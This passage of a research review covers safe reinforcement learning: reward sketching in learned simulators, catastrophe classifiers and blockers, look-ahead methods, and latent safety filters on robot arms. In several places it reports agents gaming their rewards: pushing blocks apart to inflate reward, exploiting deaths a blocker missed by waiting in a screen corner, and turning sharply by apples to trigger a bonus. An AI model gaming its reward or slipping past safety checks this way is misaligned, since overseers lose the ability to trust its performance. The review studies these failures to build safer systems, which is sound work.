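Car Racing is a harder test because the state is an image and the queries have to look like the game. ReQueST's agent reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. But the dynamics were simple, as Leike and Reddy acknowledge. The recordings came from random driving, which can itself be unsafe, and a program supplied all the labels. The experiments therefore didn't test whether recordings of people acting carefully would be enough, or whether people could make sense of the pictures.

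### People record and score the platform

Rahtz and colleagues studied both questions in the 3D arena, which contains two apples in the open and a third behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. They made small, medium and large versions of the cliff-edge arena. The larger versions are safer because the edges are further away, while the apples stay the same distance from the agent's starting point.

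Twenty contractors spent 160 hours recording about 15,000 trajectories, each up to 15 seconds long. Their instructions were to explore as thoroughly as possible, go to the middle and the edges, look at everything from many angles, and take great care not to fall. Eating apples was optional. The software randomly varied the size of each movement because the contractors could only press keys, whereas the agent could later move at any speed.

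The dynamics model learned to predict the agent's view up to 150 steps (2.5 seconds) ahead. Training over this long horizon kept its imagined trajectories coherent for longer than training on single steps would have.

One contractor then scored imagined trajectories by drawing a curve under each video, with a height between −1 and 1 at every moment. Rahtz and colleagues call these curves reward sketches. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to −1 if the agent came too close to the edge. The researchers trained a reward model on 500 sketches of random movements, then searched for 100 trajectories with the highest predicted reward and 100 with the lowest, and had those sketched as well. The 700 sketches took ten hours, a small fraction of the time spent on recordings.

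To act, the agent imagines 128 plans of 100 steps each, chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first 50 steps (0.8 seconds at 60 steps a second) and plans again. Because planning was slow, a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines.

The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. The standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but it fell at least 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Across the three arena sizes, training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by contractors. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, and they suggest that incentives for care would bring the number close to zero. Using recordings of work that people already do would also avoid adding accidents.

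In the dangerous-blocks arena, the distance between two red blocks encodes the reward that the environment sends to the agent, so an agent can get a high reward by pushing the blocks apart without eating anything. The standard agent did this and barely performed the task, while ReQueST's agent could still collect apples. Part of that advantage does not come from safety labels, because ReQueST's agent takes its reward from a model that scores pictures, and moving the blocks does not raise that reward. The agent still has to avoid bumping into the blocks, which lie on the way to the apples, and it did so less reliably in the smaller arenas.

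Rahtz and colleagues also replaced the sketches with the three labels from the original method. The resulting agent ate barely one apple per episode. Only about ten of the 500 random trajectories showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success to learn from. The same could happen with a rare hazard if people label only the moment of failure. Sketches avoid this problem because every step towards an apple provides some information.

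### Training without a recorded fall

Because contractors sometimes fell, the training data for the main dynamics models included a few unsafe states. To test whether this mattered, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained one. They trained new dynamics models on the rest, generated new imagined trajectories, collected new sketches and trained new reward models. Reusing the old sketches would have reintroduced information about falls, since some of them were of videos generated by a model trained on falls.

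The agents trained this way were about as safe in testing as the originals, with no significant difference in either the cliff-edge or the dangerous-blocks arena. An agent can therefore learn to avoid an unsafe state even when its dynamics model was trained without examples of that state.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much the researchers removed. A fall ends the trajectory, so each unsafe trajectory contains one fall. If the standard agent fell 900 times in an arena and contractors fell 3 to 20 times less often, the contractors fell 45 to 300 times. If 15,000 trajectories were recorded for that arena, 0.3 to 2 per cent of them were unsafe.

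The falls made up an even smaller share of the frames. Even if 300 falls had each lasted ten frames, they would have accounted for 3,000 of about ten million frames, or 0.03 per cent. The original dynamics models probably learned little about falling from so few examples, so it is not very surprising that removing them made no difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a large number of recorded falls would have added. The more informative result is that the agents without any recorded falls were safe at all.

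The agents were safe because the penalty began as they approached the edge, before any fall. The instructions called this penalty "all or nothing" and allowed no scores between zero and the lowest. The reward model therefore learned to penalise a strip of solid floor along the edge. The recordings contained many of these near-unsafe states because contractors had gone to the edges on purpose.

A plan that ends in a fall has to cross the strip first, so it loses reward before it reaches the edge. The dynamics model only needs to predict the view from inside the strip, which resembles views in its training data. If it wrongly predicts that the floor continues beyond the edge, the agent may still reject the plan, because the steps inside the strip have already lowered the plan's score. The strip also allows for errors in position. If the strip is one metre wide and the model misplaces the agent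 by half a metre over the 50 steps between plans, an agent that aims to stay out of the strip is still half a metre from the edge.

The dynamics model only had to predict near-unsafe states like those it had seen, and the reward model only had to score pictures like those the contractor had scored, so neither had to extrapolate to a fall. The experiment is good evidence that a system can avoid unsafe states by staying away from the states near them, but it is not evidence that the dynamics model could predict a fall or that a reward model could recognise one without labels. The problem is different for classifiers trained on real catastrophes, which have examples of the failure itself and must recognise it in new settings.

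Rahtz and colleagues removed only trajectories that contained a violation. If they had also removed those that came within a metre of the edge, the dynamics model would have had to generate close views of the edge after training only on distant ones. The contractor might then not have recognised anything to penalise. That experiment would show how far safe recordings can be from danger before the method fails, and it would take few resources to run in simulation.

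The penalty is also weaker than it may seem. The lowest score is −1 per step, and the planner reduces the weight of each later step by 1 per cent. A plan that spends all 100 steps at the lowest score therefore loses about 63 points:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{k-1} = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{0.01} \approx 63$$

Eating an apple earns a programmed bonus of 100 points, so a plan that reaches an apple early can outscore a plan that does nothing, even if the first plan spends nearly all its time in the strip. This matters less on a large platform, where the apples are far from the edges. On a task where the reward lies beside the hazard, the agent's safety would depend on the size of a bonus that someone chose for a different reason.

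The reward model is also limited because its input is a single picture of the view ahead. When the agent has its back to the edge, the picture may show only safe floor and so give no reason for a low score. In the experiment, the agent could not back over the edge because the planner considered only plans in which the agent turns on the spot and then walks forwards. If the planner allowed reversing, the reward model would need earlier pictures or some other record of where the edge is.

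The test covered 1,500 episodes for each arena, from five runs of 100 episodes with each of three reward models. All three reward models were trained on the same sketches and used the same dynamics model. The results therefore reflect chance variation in reward-model training and planning, but not how another dynamics model or set of sketches might change them. The two kinds of arena gave results that agree, which offers some reassurance on this point.

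### Hazards without a border region

This explanation also implies that the method should fail when there are no near-unsafe states, which Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge it relies on to some extent. The porcelain cup held over a stone floor is such a case, because there is no intermediate picture for a person to penalise.

The suggested practice with plastic cups could work if people label the drop itself as unsafe. The dynamics model would then only have to transfer the movement of a falling cup from plastic to porcelain, not predict the breakage. The practice would work less well if the reward model scored only the final picture, because an intact plastic cup on the floor looks harmless. Practice with cheap objects therefore makes up for the missing dynamics only if someone also decides which event in the practice runs represents the accident.

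They also suggest that an agent might avoid the hazard by following a well-rewarded path. If the reward model gives high scores for carrying the cup with the gripper closed, the robot may never consider opening it. The penalty then matters less, but this approach fails when the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks do, or when something pushes the robot off its usual path.

Other tasks have border regions that few people can reach safely. For example, only a small number of experts can fly a helicopter through aerobatic manoeuvres, and the helicopter behaves differently then than in ordinary flight. Rahtz and colleagues expect that general exploration would not be enough for this task and that the recordings would have to include the manoeuvres. The 160 hours that were enough for a flat platform are weak evidence of how much such a task would need.

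The method also assumes that a person can recognise the unsafe states or a larger region around them. Contractors can see an edge or a red block, but they would not recognise the weak floor panel as unsafe unless the video showed the fall, even if the dynamics model had learned that the panel gives way. Rahtz and colleagues raise a related concern that future AI systems might tamper with their own rewards in ways that people cannot recognise.

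### Errors in the learned simulator

The imagined videos were good enough to score, but they contained errors that matter for safety. If the red blocks were not visible in the first frame of an episode, the dynamics model would generate blocks in arbitrary places. Rahtz and colleagues dealt with this by starting the agent only where it was likely to see the blocks. A real robot cannot always start with every hazard in view. A model that generates unseen parts of a scene arbitrarily can add a hazard that does not exist, causing a false alarm, or leave out a real one.

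Long imagined trajectories sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and the predicted reward rose and fell with them. Because distorted videos received a neutral score, a plan that led to a blurred picture could score higher than one that led to a clear view of the edge.

The researchers trained dynamics models on datasets of different sizes, up to 100,000 trajectories of random movement, and the prediction error fell smoothly as the dataset grew. Even with the largest dataset, predictions were still somewhat blurred and incoherent, and the researchers suspected that the network's design, rather than the amount of data, had become the main limit. Later video world models produce much sharper pictures, but these can still show the wrong outcome.

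Performance, measured by apples eaten, stopped improving after roughly 250 labelled sketches. Because this measure does not count falls, the result does not show how many labels a safe agent needs. Hazards that appear in only a few sketches could require many more labels. When training the reward model, Rahtz and colleagues filled 30 per cent of each batch with pictures scored as close to a hazard, so that the far more common uneventful pictures would not dominate training.

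The programmed bonus for eating apples also caused trouble. The software could not detect an apple being eaten in an imagined video, so it awarded the bonus when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. This happens when the agent reaches an apple and the apple disappears, but also when the agent approaches an apple and turns sharply away, which some agents did repeatedly. Walking straight from an apple to the edge would also earn the bonus, because the predicted reward near the edge is well below 0.1. Rahtz and colleagues describe only the turning, but the rule shows how a hand-written bonus can reward a movement that the human labels penalise.

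In principle, engineers could check an agent before deployment by running it in the learned simulator and counting the falls. Rahtz and colleagues conclude that their dynamics models were too poor for this, because the simulated episodes neither stayed coherent for their full length nor closely matched the real environment. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough to help an agent plan a second or two ahead but too inaccurate to certify that agent over a whole episode.

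They tried to judge the components separately instead. They tested the dynamics model by comparing its predictions with held-out recordings, and by walking around the simulated arena themselves to see what happened in unusual cases, such as backing off the edge. They measured the reward model's error on held-out sketches, but that error poorly predicted how well the agent performed. One reason was that the scored videos showed random movements and extreme predicted rewards, while the deployed agent visited a different mix of states.

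In the end, the researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the test arena and comparing the results, which they point out nobody could do for a real task. The count of training falls includes only the contractors' mistakes, so it omits any falls during these runs. The standard agent's count also omits its tuning runs, so the comparison between the methods may still be fair. But a team that tuned a physical robot this way would have to add every accident during tuning to the total. The result without recorded falls needs the same qualification, because the researchers had chosen settings using an environment in which agents could fall, even though the dynamics data contained no unsafe states.

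### Driving inside the simulator

Searching for informative trajectories takes a lot of computation, and the user has to wait while the algorithm alternates between searching, labelling and training. Kazantzidis and colleagues replace the search with a person who drives through the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately causes accidents. Their method, DROPJ, then samples pairs of short clips from the drive. The user says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better.

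The reward model learns from a number $\mu$ between 0 and 1 for each pair, where 1 means a complete preference for the first clip and 0.5 means no preference. Suppose the first clip is preferable. In one suggested setting, $\mu$ is 1 if the second clip is unsafe and 0.75 if both are safe and the first is merely better. The predicted probability that the user prefers the first clip depends on $\Delta$, the difference between the total predicted rewards of the two clips:

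$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

To match a target of 0.75, the difference in reward must be $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. No finite difference matches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart, and this is how the labels prioritize safety. Safety is still a preference rather than a strict limit, because many good steps can offset one unsafe step in a plan's total reward.

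If both clips are unsafe, $\mu$ is 0.5, so the reward model learns to treat driving onto the grass and colliding as equally bad. A second version avoids this by asking for the most serious problem in either clip and giving each kind of problem its own weight. In a modified Car Racing game with potholes and other cars, an engineer could rank collisions as worse than potholes and potholes as worse than grass.

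In experiments with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that generating clips by driving in the simulator took much less computation than other methods and could also improve the agent's performance. Asking users why they held a preference could make the agent safer, but sometimes it performed worse or became less safe in another respect.

Their advice to include past failures or controlled unsafe runs in the dynamics data is compatible with the result from the platform, where removing such trajectories made no difference, if the recordings serve different purposes. On the platform, people penalised the approach to the edge, which safe recordings already showed. A person who drives into a pothole to demonstrate the danger needs the simulator to show how the car slows down, and recordings of cars that avoided every pothole do not contain that information.

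## Experiments with catastrophe classifiers in unfamiliar environments

People penalised the platform's edge without any agent having to fall from it. Another approach is to let agents fail in a few environments, train a classifier on those failures, and use it to recognise the same hazard in new environments. Most work on these classifiers uses "catastrophe" to mean entering an unsafe state, and most of it uses simulated games.

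### Early classifiers

As an agent improves, its recent data contain fewer catastrophes, and training on those data can erase what its network learned about avoiding them. To prevent this, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) adds a second network, called a "fear model", that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent receives a penalty proportional to that probability.

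In Cart-Pole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, a fear model that predicted danger only in the last five steps before a catastrophe failed on some runs, because by then no action could save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the warning period to 20 steps.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate a person who watched an agent play an Atari game for about four hours and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The Blocker then took over from the person. Agents had no catastrophes under the Blocker in Pong or Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen simple catastrophes to prevent. In Road Runner, the agent's death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

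An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. The agent could repeat the first level and score more points by dying at the right moment, so it gained from any death that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, it learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker probably missed the danger because this position looks unlike the others in the game. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20. A planner that searches imagined trajectories for high reward could also find a classifier's errors.

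Later systems automate more of the person's role. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), for example, a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, while a person remains as a backstop. Saunders and colleagues also suggested using a dynamics model so that an agent could learn which actions are catastrophic by exploring only safe regions.

### One lava cell in a small grid

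*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019) tested whether agents avoid a familiar danger in new environments. Each environment was a 5×5 grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent gained a point for reaching the goal, lost a point for stepping onto the lava, and got nothing if it did neither within 50 steps. Only the starting layout differed between environments.

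The basic agent, a standard deep Q-network (DQN), learned by trial and error in up to 1,000 training grids. Even agents that performed perfectly in those grids sometimes stepped onto lava in new ones, which is a poor result for a rule as simple as avoiding lava. The network's design may be partly responsible, because a fully connected network has no built-in assumption that lava is the same wherever it appears in the grid.

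Kenton and colleagues tried several changes, including these two:

- **An ensemble.** They trained nine networks separately and averaged their estimates of each action's value. In one new grid, a network acting alone would have stepped into the lava, but the average favoured a safe move.
- **A blocking classifier.** They recorded every state and action from training, along with whether a catastrophe followed, and trained a classifier on these records. If the classifier rejects the agent's preferred action in a new grid, the agent tries its next choice. If it rejects every action, the episode ends.

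Both changes significantly reduced catastrophes, even with few training grids. However, with more than 100 training grids, agents with the blocking classifier alone reached the goal less often than the basic agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have ended some episodes too early. They count running out of time as an acceptable failure, so by their standard a drop in catastrophes can justify solving fewer grids. But a classifier that blocked every action would also prevent catastrophes, so the number of grids solved matters too.

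In one version of the task the agent saw the whole grid, and in another it uncovered the grid through a 3×3 window. Seeing the whole grid helped agents reach the goal but made little difference to how often they caused catastrophes. The smaller window already shows any lava the agent could step onto next, so the agents had the information they needed and erred in judging the action.

### A jump that ends in lava

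Kenton and colleagues then used CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin through automatically generated levels. They removed every obstacle except lava, trained five agents on each set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, and combined the agents by majority vote or by averaging. Neither method significantly reduced catastrophes in new levels, though both helped slightly with 10 training levels. The researchers did not try a blocking classifier in CoinRun.

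They suspect the difference comes from the delay between the mistake and the catastrophe. In the grid, the agent reaches the lava one step after choosing the wrong action. In CoinRun, it lands in the lava several steps after jumping and cannot change course in the air.

To investigate, they tested whether the five agents could predict a catastrophe in time to call for help. Each agent estimates how much reward it will collect from the current state. The warning score combined the mean $\mu$ of these estimates with their standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures disagreement:

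$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part of the score counts. On 1,000 new levels, the score predicted catastrophes much better one step ahead than ten. Including the disagreement helped most for one-step predictions by agents trained on only 10 levels. Newer uncertainty estimates may do better.

This pattern fits the explanation, but other differences between the experiments could also account for it. Ten steps before a catastrophe, the agent may not have decided to jump, so predicting the catastrophe also requires predicting the agent's later choices. CoinRun differs from the grid in other ways too, including its images and the learning algorithm. The easiest warning to give, one step before the agent lands in lava, is useless in practice because the agent can't avoid the lava once it has jumped.

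Recent driving experiments give mixed evidence on whether early warnings help prevent catastrophes. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) added a hazard signal from a vision-language model, a pretrained model that interprets images and text. On new maps of medium difficulty, catastrophes fell from 41 to 26 per cent of episodes, which the paper attributes to merging traffic giving several steps of warning. On hard maps they fell only from 33 to 31 per cent. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used similar signals, and catastrophes fell by 12 percentage points on hard maps, did not detectably change on medium ones, and rose by 19 points on easy ones, though the easy result comes from only three training runs. Traffic density and map size both varied between difficulty levels, so these results cannot isolate the effect of warning time.

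### Using a dynamics model to look ahead

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Look Before You Leap*. In their PuckWorld tasks, a puck must reach a target without touching a barrier in the middle. Two versions differ only in the puck's maximum acceleration, which is 0.025 in one and 0.002 in the other. The top speed is 0.025 units per step in both, so the puck with the higher acceleration can stop almost at once. By the formula used for the sliding agent on the platform, the other puck needs $0.025^2 / (2 \times 0.002) \approx 0.16$ units to stop, a distance it covers in just over six steps at top speed. A classifier that checks only the next step covers at most 0.025 units of travel, so it detects the danger too late for this puck to stop.

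The experimental results matched this calculation. A one-step blocker like the one Saunders and colleagues built worked for the strong puck and failed for the weak one. Because only the acceleration had changed, this is good evidence that delay alone can make an otherwise working classifier fail.

Xu and colleagues then added a learned dynamics model in a method called MBHI (model-based reinforcement learning with human intervention). Before each action, MBHI does the following:

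1. It generates an imagined trajectory by applying the agent's current policy in the dynamics model.
2. An ensemble of four classifiers estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each imagined step.
3. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, which was 0.96 in PuckWorld, a planner replaces the action with a safer one.

For the weak puck, MBHI predicted ten steps ahead. At top speed, the puck travels 0.25 units in that time, well over its stopping distance. MBHI had almost no collisions in either version, and predicting further ahead made little difference once the predictions covered enough distance to stop. It also had fewer catastrophes than the one-step blocker in three harder tasks with a simulated arm and a four-legged robot. Some of that advantage may come from other parts of the method, which changed how the agent explored and the rewards it received near danger.

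As in the reachability calculation, a person has to label only the failures. A fear model also has to learn the braking distance from catastrophes, so if the brakes became weaker, it would need new examples of collisions caused by late braking. A dynamics model could learn the new braking distance in open space. Xu and colleagues did not test this advantage, because their dynamics model started from 100,000 steps of random actions, which could include collisions.

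Thomas and colleagues also look ahead with a dynamics model, but an engineer's rule replaces the classifier. During training, they treat failure as a permanent state that costs $C$ at every step. An agent in an unrecoverable state can still collect rewards until it fails, so $C$ must be large enough to outweigh them:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and $H$ is the longest possible delay before failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty must exceed 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and about 150 for 500 steps. Longer delays therefore require larger penalties as well as longer predictions.

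Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on four simulated robots, each of which had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with its head. The algorithm matched or outperformed methods without a dynamics model, with a fraction of the violations. Imagined trajectories of ten steps worked slightly better than those of five.

Both sets of experiments show that a dynamics model can handle a short delay between an action and the unsafe state it causes, but in each set, agents were trained and tested in the same environment. In a new CoinRun level, the model would also have to predict jumps over unfamiliar terrain, and the classifier would have to recognise lava there. Neither set of experiments shows whether the model and classifier would succeed together.

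### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when unsafe states are rare. If 0.1 per cent of 100,000 states are unsafe, a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on both classes catches 99 of the 100 unsafe states. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only about 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms are correct.

The share of alarms that are true falls further as an agent becomes safer. In the Pong experiment, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe that the person had to block. This rate fell to about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes. The table applies the same hypothetical classifier at each rate.

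| Share of states that are unsafe | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 166 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

Looking ahead can increase false alarms. If a classifier wrongly rejects 1 per cent of safe states, it may reject as many as 10 per cent of safe ten-step trajectories, because a single false alarm is enough to reject a whole trajectory. A high threshold like the one in MBHI reduces false alarms but may cause the classifier to miss hazards.

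Labeling also takes longer when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. For Pong this was $0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120$, or a little over four hours. With one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Xu and colleagues made catastrophes more common while collecting labels by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle and hiding the penalty for hitting it. This is practical in a simulator but would cause more accidents with a real robot.

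Agents can also train on the available examples more often. Many agents learn from a limited store of past experience where new data replace old, so rare catastrophes eventually disappear from it. Lipton and colleagues kept states that preceded catastrophes in a separate store and drew half of each training batch from it. Xu and colleagues also stored safe and unsafe examples separately and sampled them equally. They credit the equal sampling with part of the reduction in catastrophes, even when their one-step blocker was otherwise ineffective.

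Balanced sampling changes what the classifier's output means. A classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples learns probabilities for a world in which half of all states are unsafe. If the true share is $\pi$, its output $p$ needs a correction:

$$\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1 - p_{\text{true}}} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \times \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.001$, an output of 99 per cent corresponds to a true probability of only about 9 per cent. During training, Xu and colleagues correct for the sampling by weighting the examples differently. The correction matters less if engineers choose the alarm threshold using tests with realistic proportions of safe and unsafe states.

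Repeating examples also does not add new kinds of failure. If the Road Runner Blocker's training data contained no deaths in the top corner, resampling could not have added one. Lipton and colleagues also found that sampling catastrophes more often did not help an agent without a fear model. In their experiments, the agent needed a signal that identified the states leading up to a catastrophe.

### From three agents to sixteen

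In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) studied policies trained on data with few unsafe states. They trained simulated robots in teams of three to cross a shared space. A safety filter with known dynamics corrected every unsafe action, which prevented collisions during training, but the data contained few near-collisions. They then removed the filter and tested the policies in teams of 16.

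Two policies trained only on the filtered experience collided in every episode with 16 agents. The researchers also trained policies on synthetic near-collisions. They placed agents close to obstacles, walls or one another and used the filter's response as the correct action. As with labels on imagined states, no agent had to visit these situations. Policies with this extra training collided in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes with 16 agents, depending on the learning method.

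The larger team also has more chances to collide, since 3 agents form 3 pairs and 16 form 120. One of the policies without synthetic examples had collided in 8 per cent of episodes with three agents. If all those collisions were between agents, and each pair had the same independent risk in both team sizes, $1 - 0.92^{40}$, or 96 per cent, of episodes with 16 agents would include a collision. The rise to 100 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the policy itself became less safe. Comparing policies in teams of 16 is more informative because they all had the same number of pairs. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) also reports that several methods trained with three agents became less safe as the team grew, while its own method remained safe.

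The policy that had collided in 8 per cent of episodes still brought 99.9 per cent of agents to their goals in teams of 16, so its ability to do the task had generalised even though its safety had not. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this gap can come from the problem itself. They prove that, for a class of linear control systems, a small change in the task can require a larger change in the best safe controller than in the best controller that ignores safety. They also trained a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent to imitate safe and unsafe teachers. The safe teachers were about as easy to imitate as the unsafe ones on familiar tasks, but considerably harder on new tasks.

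These experiments test learned policies, and Gadipudi and colleagues also test learned values, which are estimates of future reward. None of the experiments tests a learned dynamics model. A planner with such a model can calculate a new action for each situation, so it may avoid some of this difficulty. Its model and classifier would still need to remain accurate in crowded scenes.

The multi-agent results also show that a test can fail to reveal a lack of coverage. Gadipudi and colleagues varied the weight given to the filter's responses in training. At all four settings, the policies had no collisions in 300 episodes with three agents, but with 16 agents the same policies collided in 1.3 to 36 per cent of episodes.

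## Robot experiments with safety filters inside a world model

MBHI, the look-ahead method tested on the puck, checks a single imagined trajectory that follows the agent's current policy. A latent safety filter instead learns in advance whether any sequence of actions from a given latent state could still avoid failure. Nakamura and colleagues developed it for tasks where neither the physics nor the failure is easy to write as a formula. Their main example is a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets.

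### Building the filter

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers record the robot acting in many ways, including badly, and train a world model on the recordings. An encoder turns camera images into a latent state $z$, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state $z'$ for each action.
2. A person marks the recorded images that show a failure.
3. The engineers train a failure classifier $\ell(z)$ on the labelled latent states, so that its output is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
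4. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses imagined trajectories to learn a safety value $V(z)$ and a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value.

The safety value is defined by the reachability equation from the platform example, with latent states in place of true ones:

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\}$$

When the robot is running, the filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small positive threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

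Suppose the bag can be in only three states: resting on the table (A), yanked up with the sweets still inside (B), or spilled (C). The classifier gives A and B a score of 1 and C a score of −1. From A, the robot can wait, which leaves the bag in A, or yank it, which leads to B. From B, every action leads to C, where the sweets stay. Working backwards from the spill gives:

$$V(C) = -1$$
$$V(B) = \min\{1, V(C)\} = -1$$
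$$V(A) = \min\{1, \max\{V(A), V(B)\}\} = 1$$

The filter therefore lets the robot wait but stops it from yanking, although nobody labelled B as dangerous. In a real recording, many latent states lie between the yank and the spill, and the world model can predict others that are not in any recording. The negative value passes back through all of these states until it reaches one from which some action avoids the spill.

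The last line of the calculation has a gap, because any value of $V(A)$ between −1 and 1 would satisfy it. Nakamura and colleagues close the gap with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\}$$

For waiting in A, this becomes $V(A) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V(A)$, and the only solution is 1. The discount also weakens early warnings. A state $k$ steps before an unavoidable spill has value $1 - 2\gamma^k$, which is positive when $k$ is at least about 69 if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only when $k$ is at least about 6,900 if $\gamma = 0.9999$, as Nakamura and colleagues used.

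Errors spread backwards in the same way. If the classifier misses the spill and gives C a score of 1, then B also gets a value of 1. If the classifier is right but the dynamics model wrongly predicts that lowering the bag from B returns it to A, $V(B)$ is again 1 and the filter permits the yank. Because the equation uses only the best action, one false prediction that an action will prevent the spill is enough to cause this error, even if the model correctly predicts that every other action will fail. Wrongly predicting a spill after a safe action does no harm if the model correctly predicts that another action is safe. The calculation is therefore more sensitive to optimistic errors in the dynamics than to pessimistic ones.

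In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) deliberately caused an optimistic error. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Existing latent safety filters reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle. A similar failure occurred without any added disturbance when a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The standard filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, even though the training data included 1,286 failed trajectories.

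One safety filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. If recent predictions have been wrong, the filter searches a wider region around its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds there. This prevented many failures in simulation and on a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin. However, the filter can react only after prediction errors appear.

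The smoothness of the classifier's score also affects how gradually the filter can correct the robot. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Lipschitz constant of the safety value grows in proportion to that of the classifier's score. If the score jumps at the edge of failure, the safety value can jump too, which makes gradual corrections difficult. With a smoother score, the filter could adjust actions gradually instead of switching to the safety policy at the last moment, and the robot completed its task twice as often.

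### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The task was simple enough that they could calculate the correct safety value for every state. Using only pictures and the car's heading, the filter missed about 1 per cent of the unrecoverable and unsafe states and raised false alarms for about 3 per cent of the safe ones. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible. A filter with access to the car's true state did so from 246.

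The training data contained many unsafe states because the car drove at random for 2,000 trajectories, the obstacle covered about a fifth of the arena, and recording continued after collisions. The result therefore shows that a world model can replace known dynamics when the data cover both safe and unsafe states well, but the experiment did not test training data in which unsafe states are rare.

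In another version, the training data contained no right turns, and the filter rejected states from which the car could escape only by turning right. These were false alarms because the missing data concerned a way out of danger. If the data had instead lacked examples of an action that causes danger, the same method could have missed hazards.

The next task was to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The simulated robot could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one unsafe sequence, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value became negative at step 14, when they began to tip. In 50 trials, the filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 and increased successful lifts from 32 to 40. The filter was still far from reliable, and 50 trials are too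 few to measure the improvement precisely.

For the test with real sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories of an arm handling an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them. In the other 300, a person controlled the arm and lifted the bag, spilling nothing in 150 and deliberately spilling sweets on the table in 150. The deliberate spills made up 11.5 per cent of the recordings. Labelling took one researcher about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per recording, because the researcher only had to find the first frame that showed a spill, and every later frame also counted as a failure.

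The researchers also needed a robot policy that would regularly cause spills, so they trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. Without the seal, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85 per cent of them. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those runs lost a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24 per cent of the sweets. The filter also did not disrupt a policy trained on safe lifts, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

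The spill experiment is good evidence that a filter can prevent a failure that is hard to describe mathematically, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without examples of the failure. In the platform experiment, people penalised a strip of solid floor next to the edge, so the dynamics model did not have to predict a fall. In the spill experiment, the model had to predict that a movement would end in a spill, and its training data included 150 deliberate spills. Nakamura and colleagues say that the world model needs some unsafe data, since the filter can protect only against outcomes that the model can predict.

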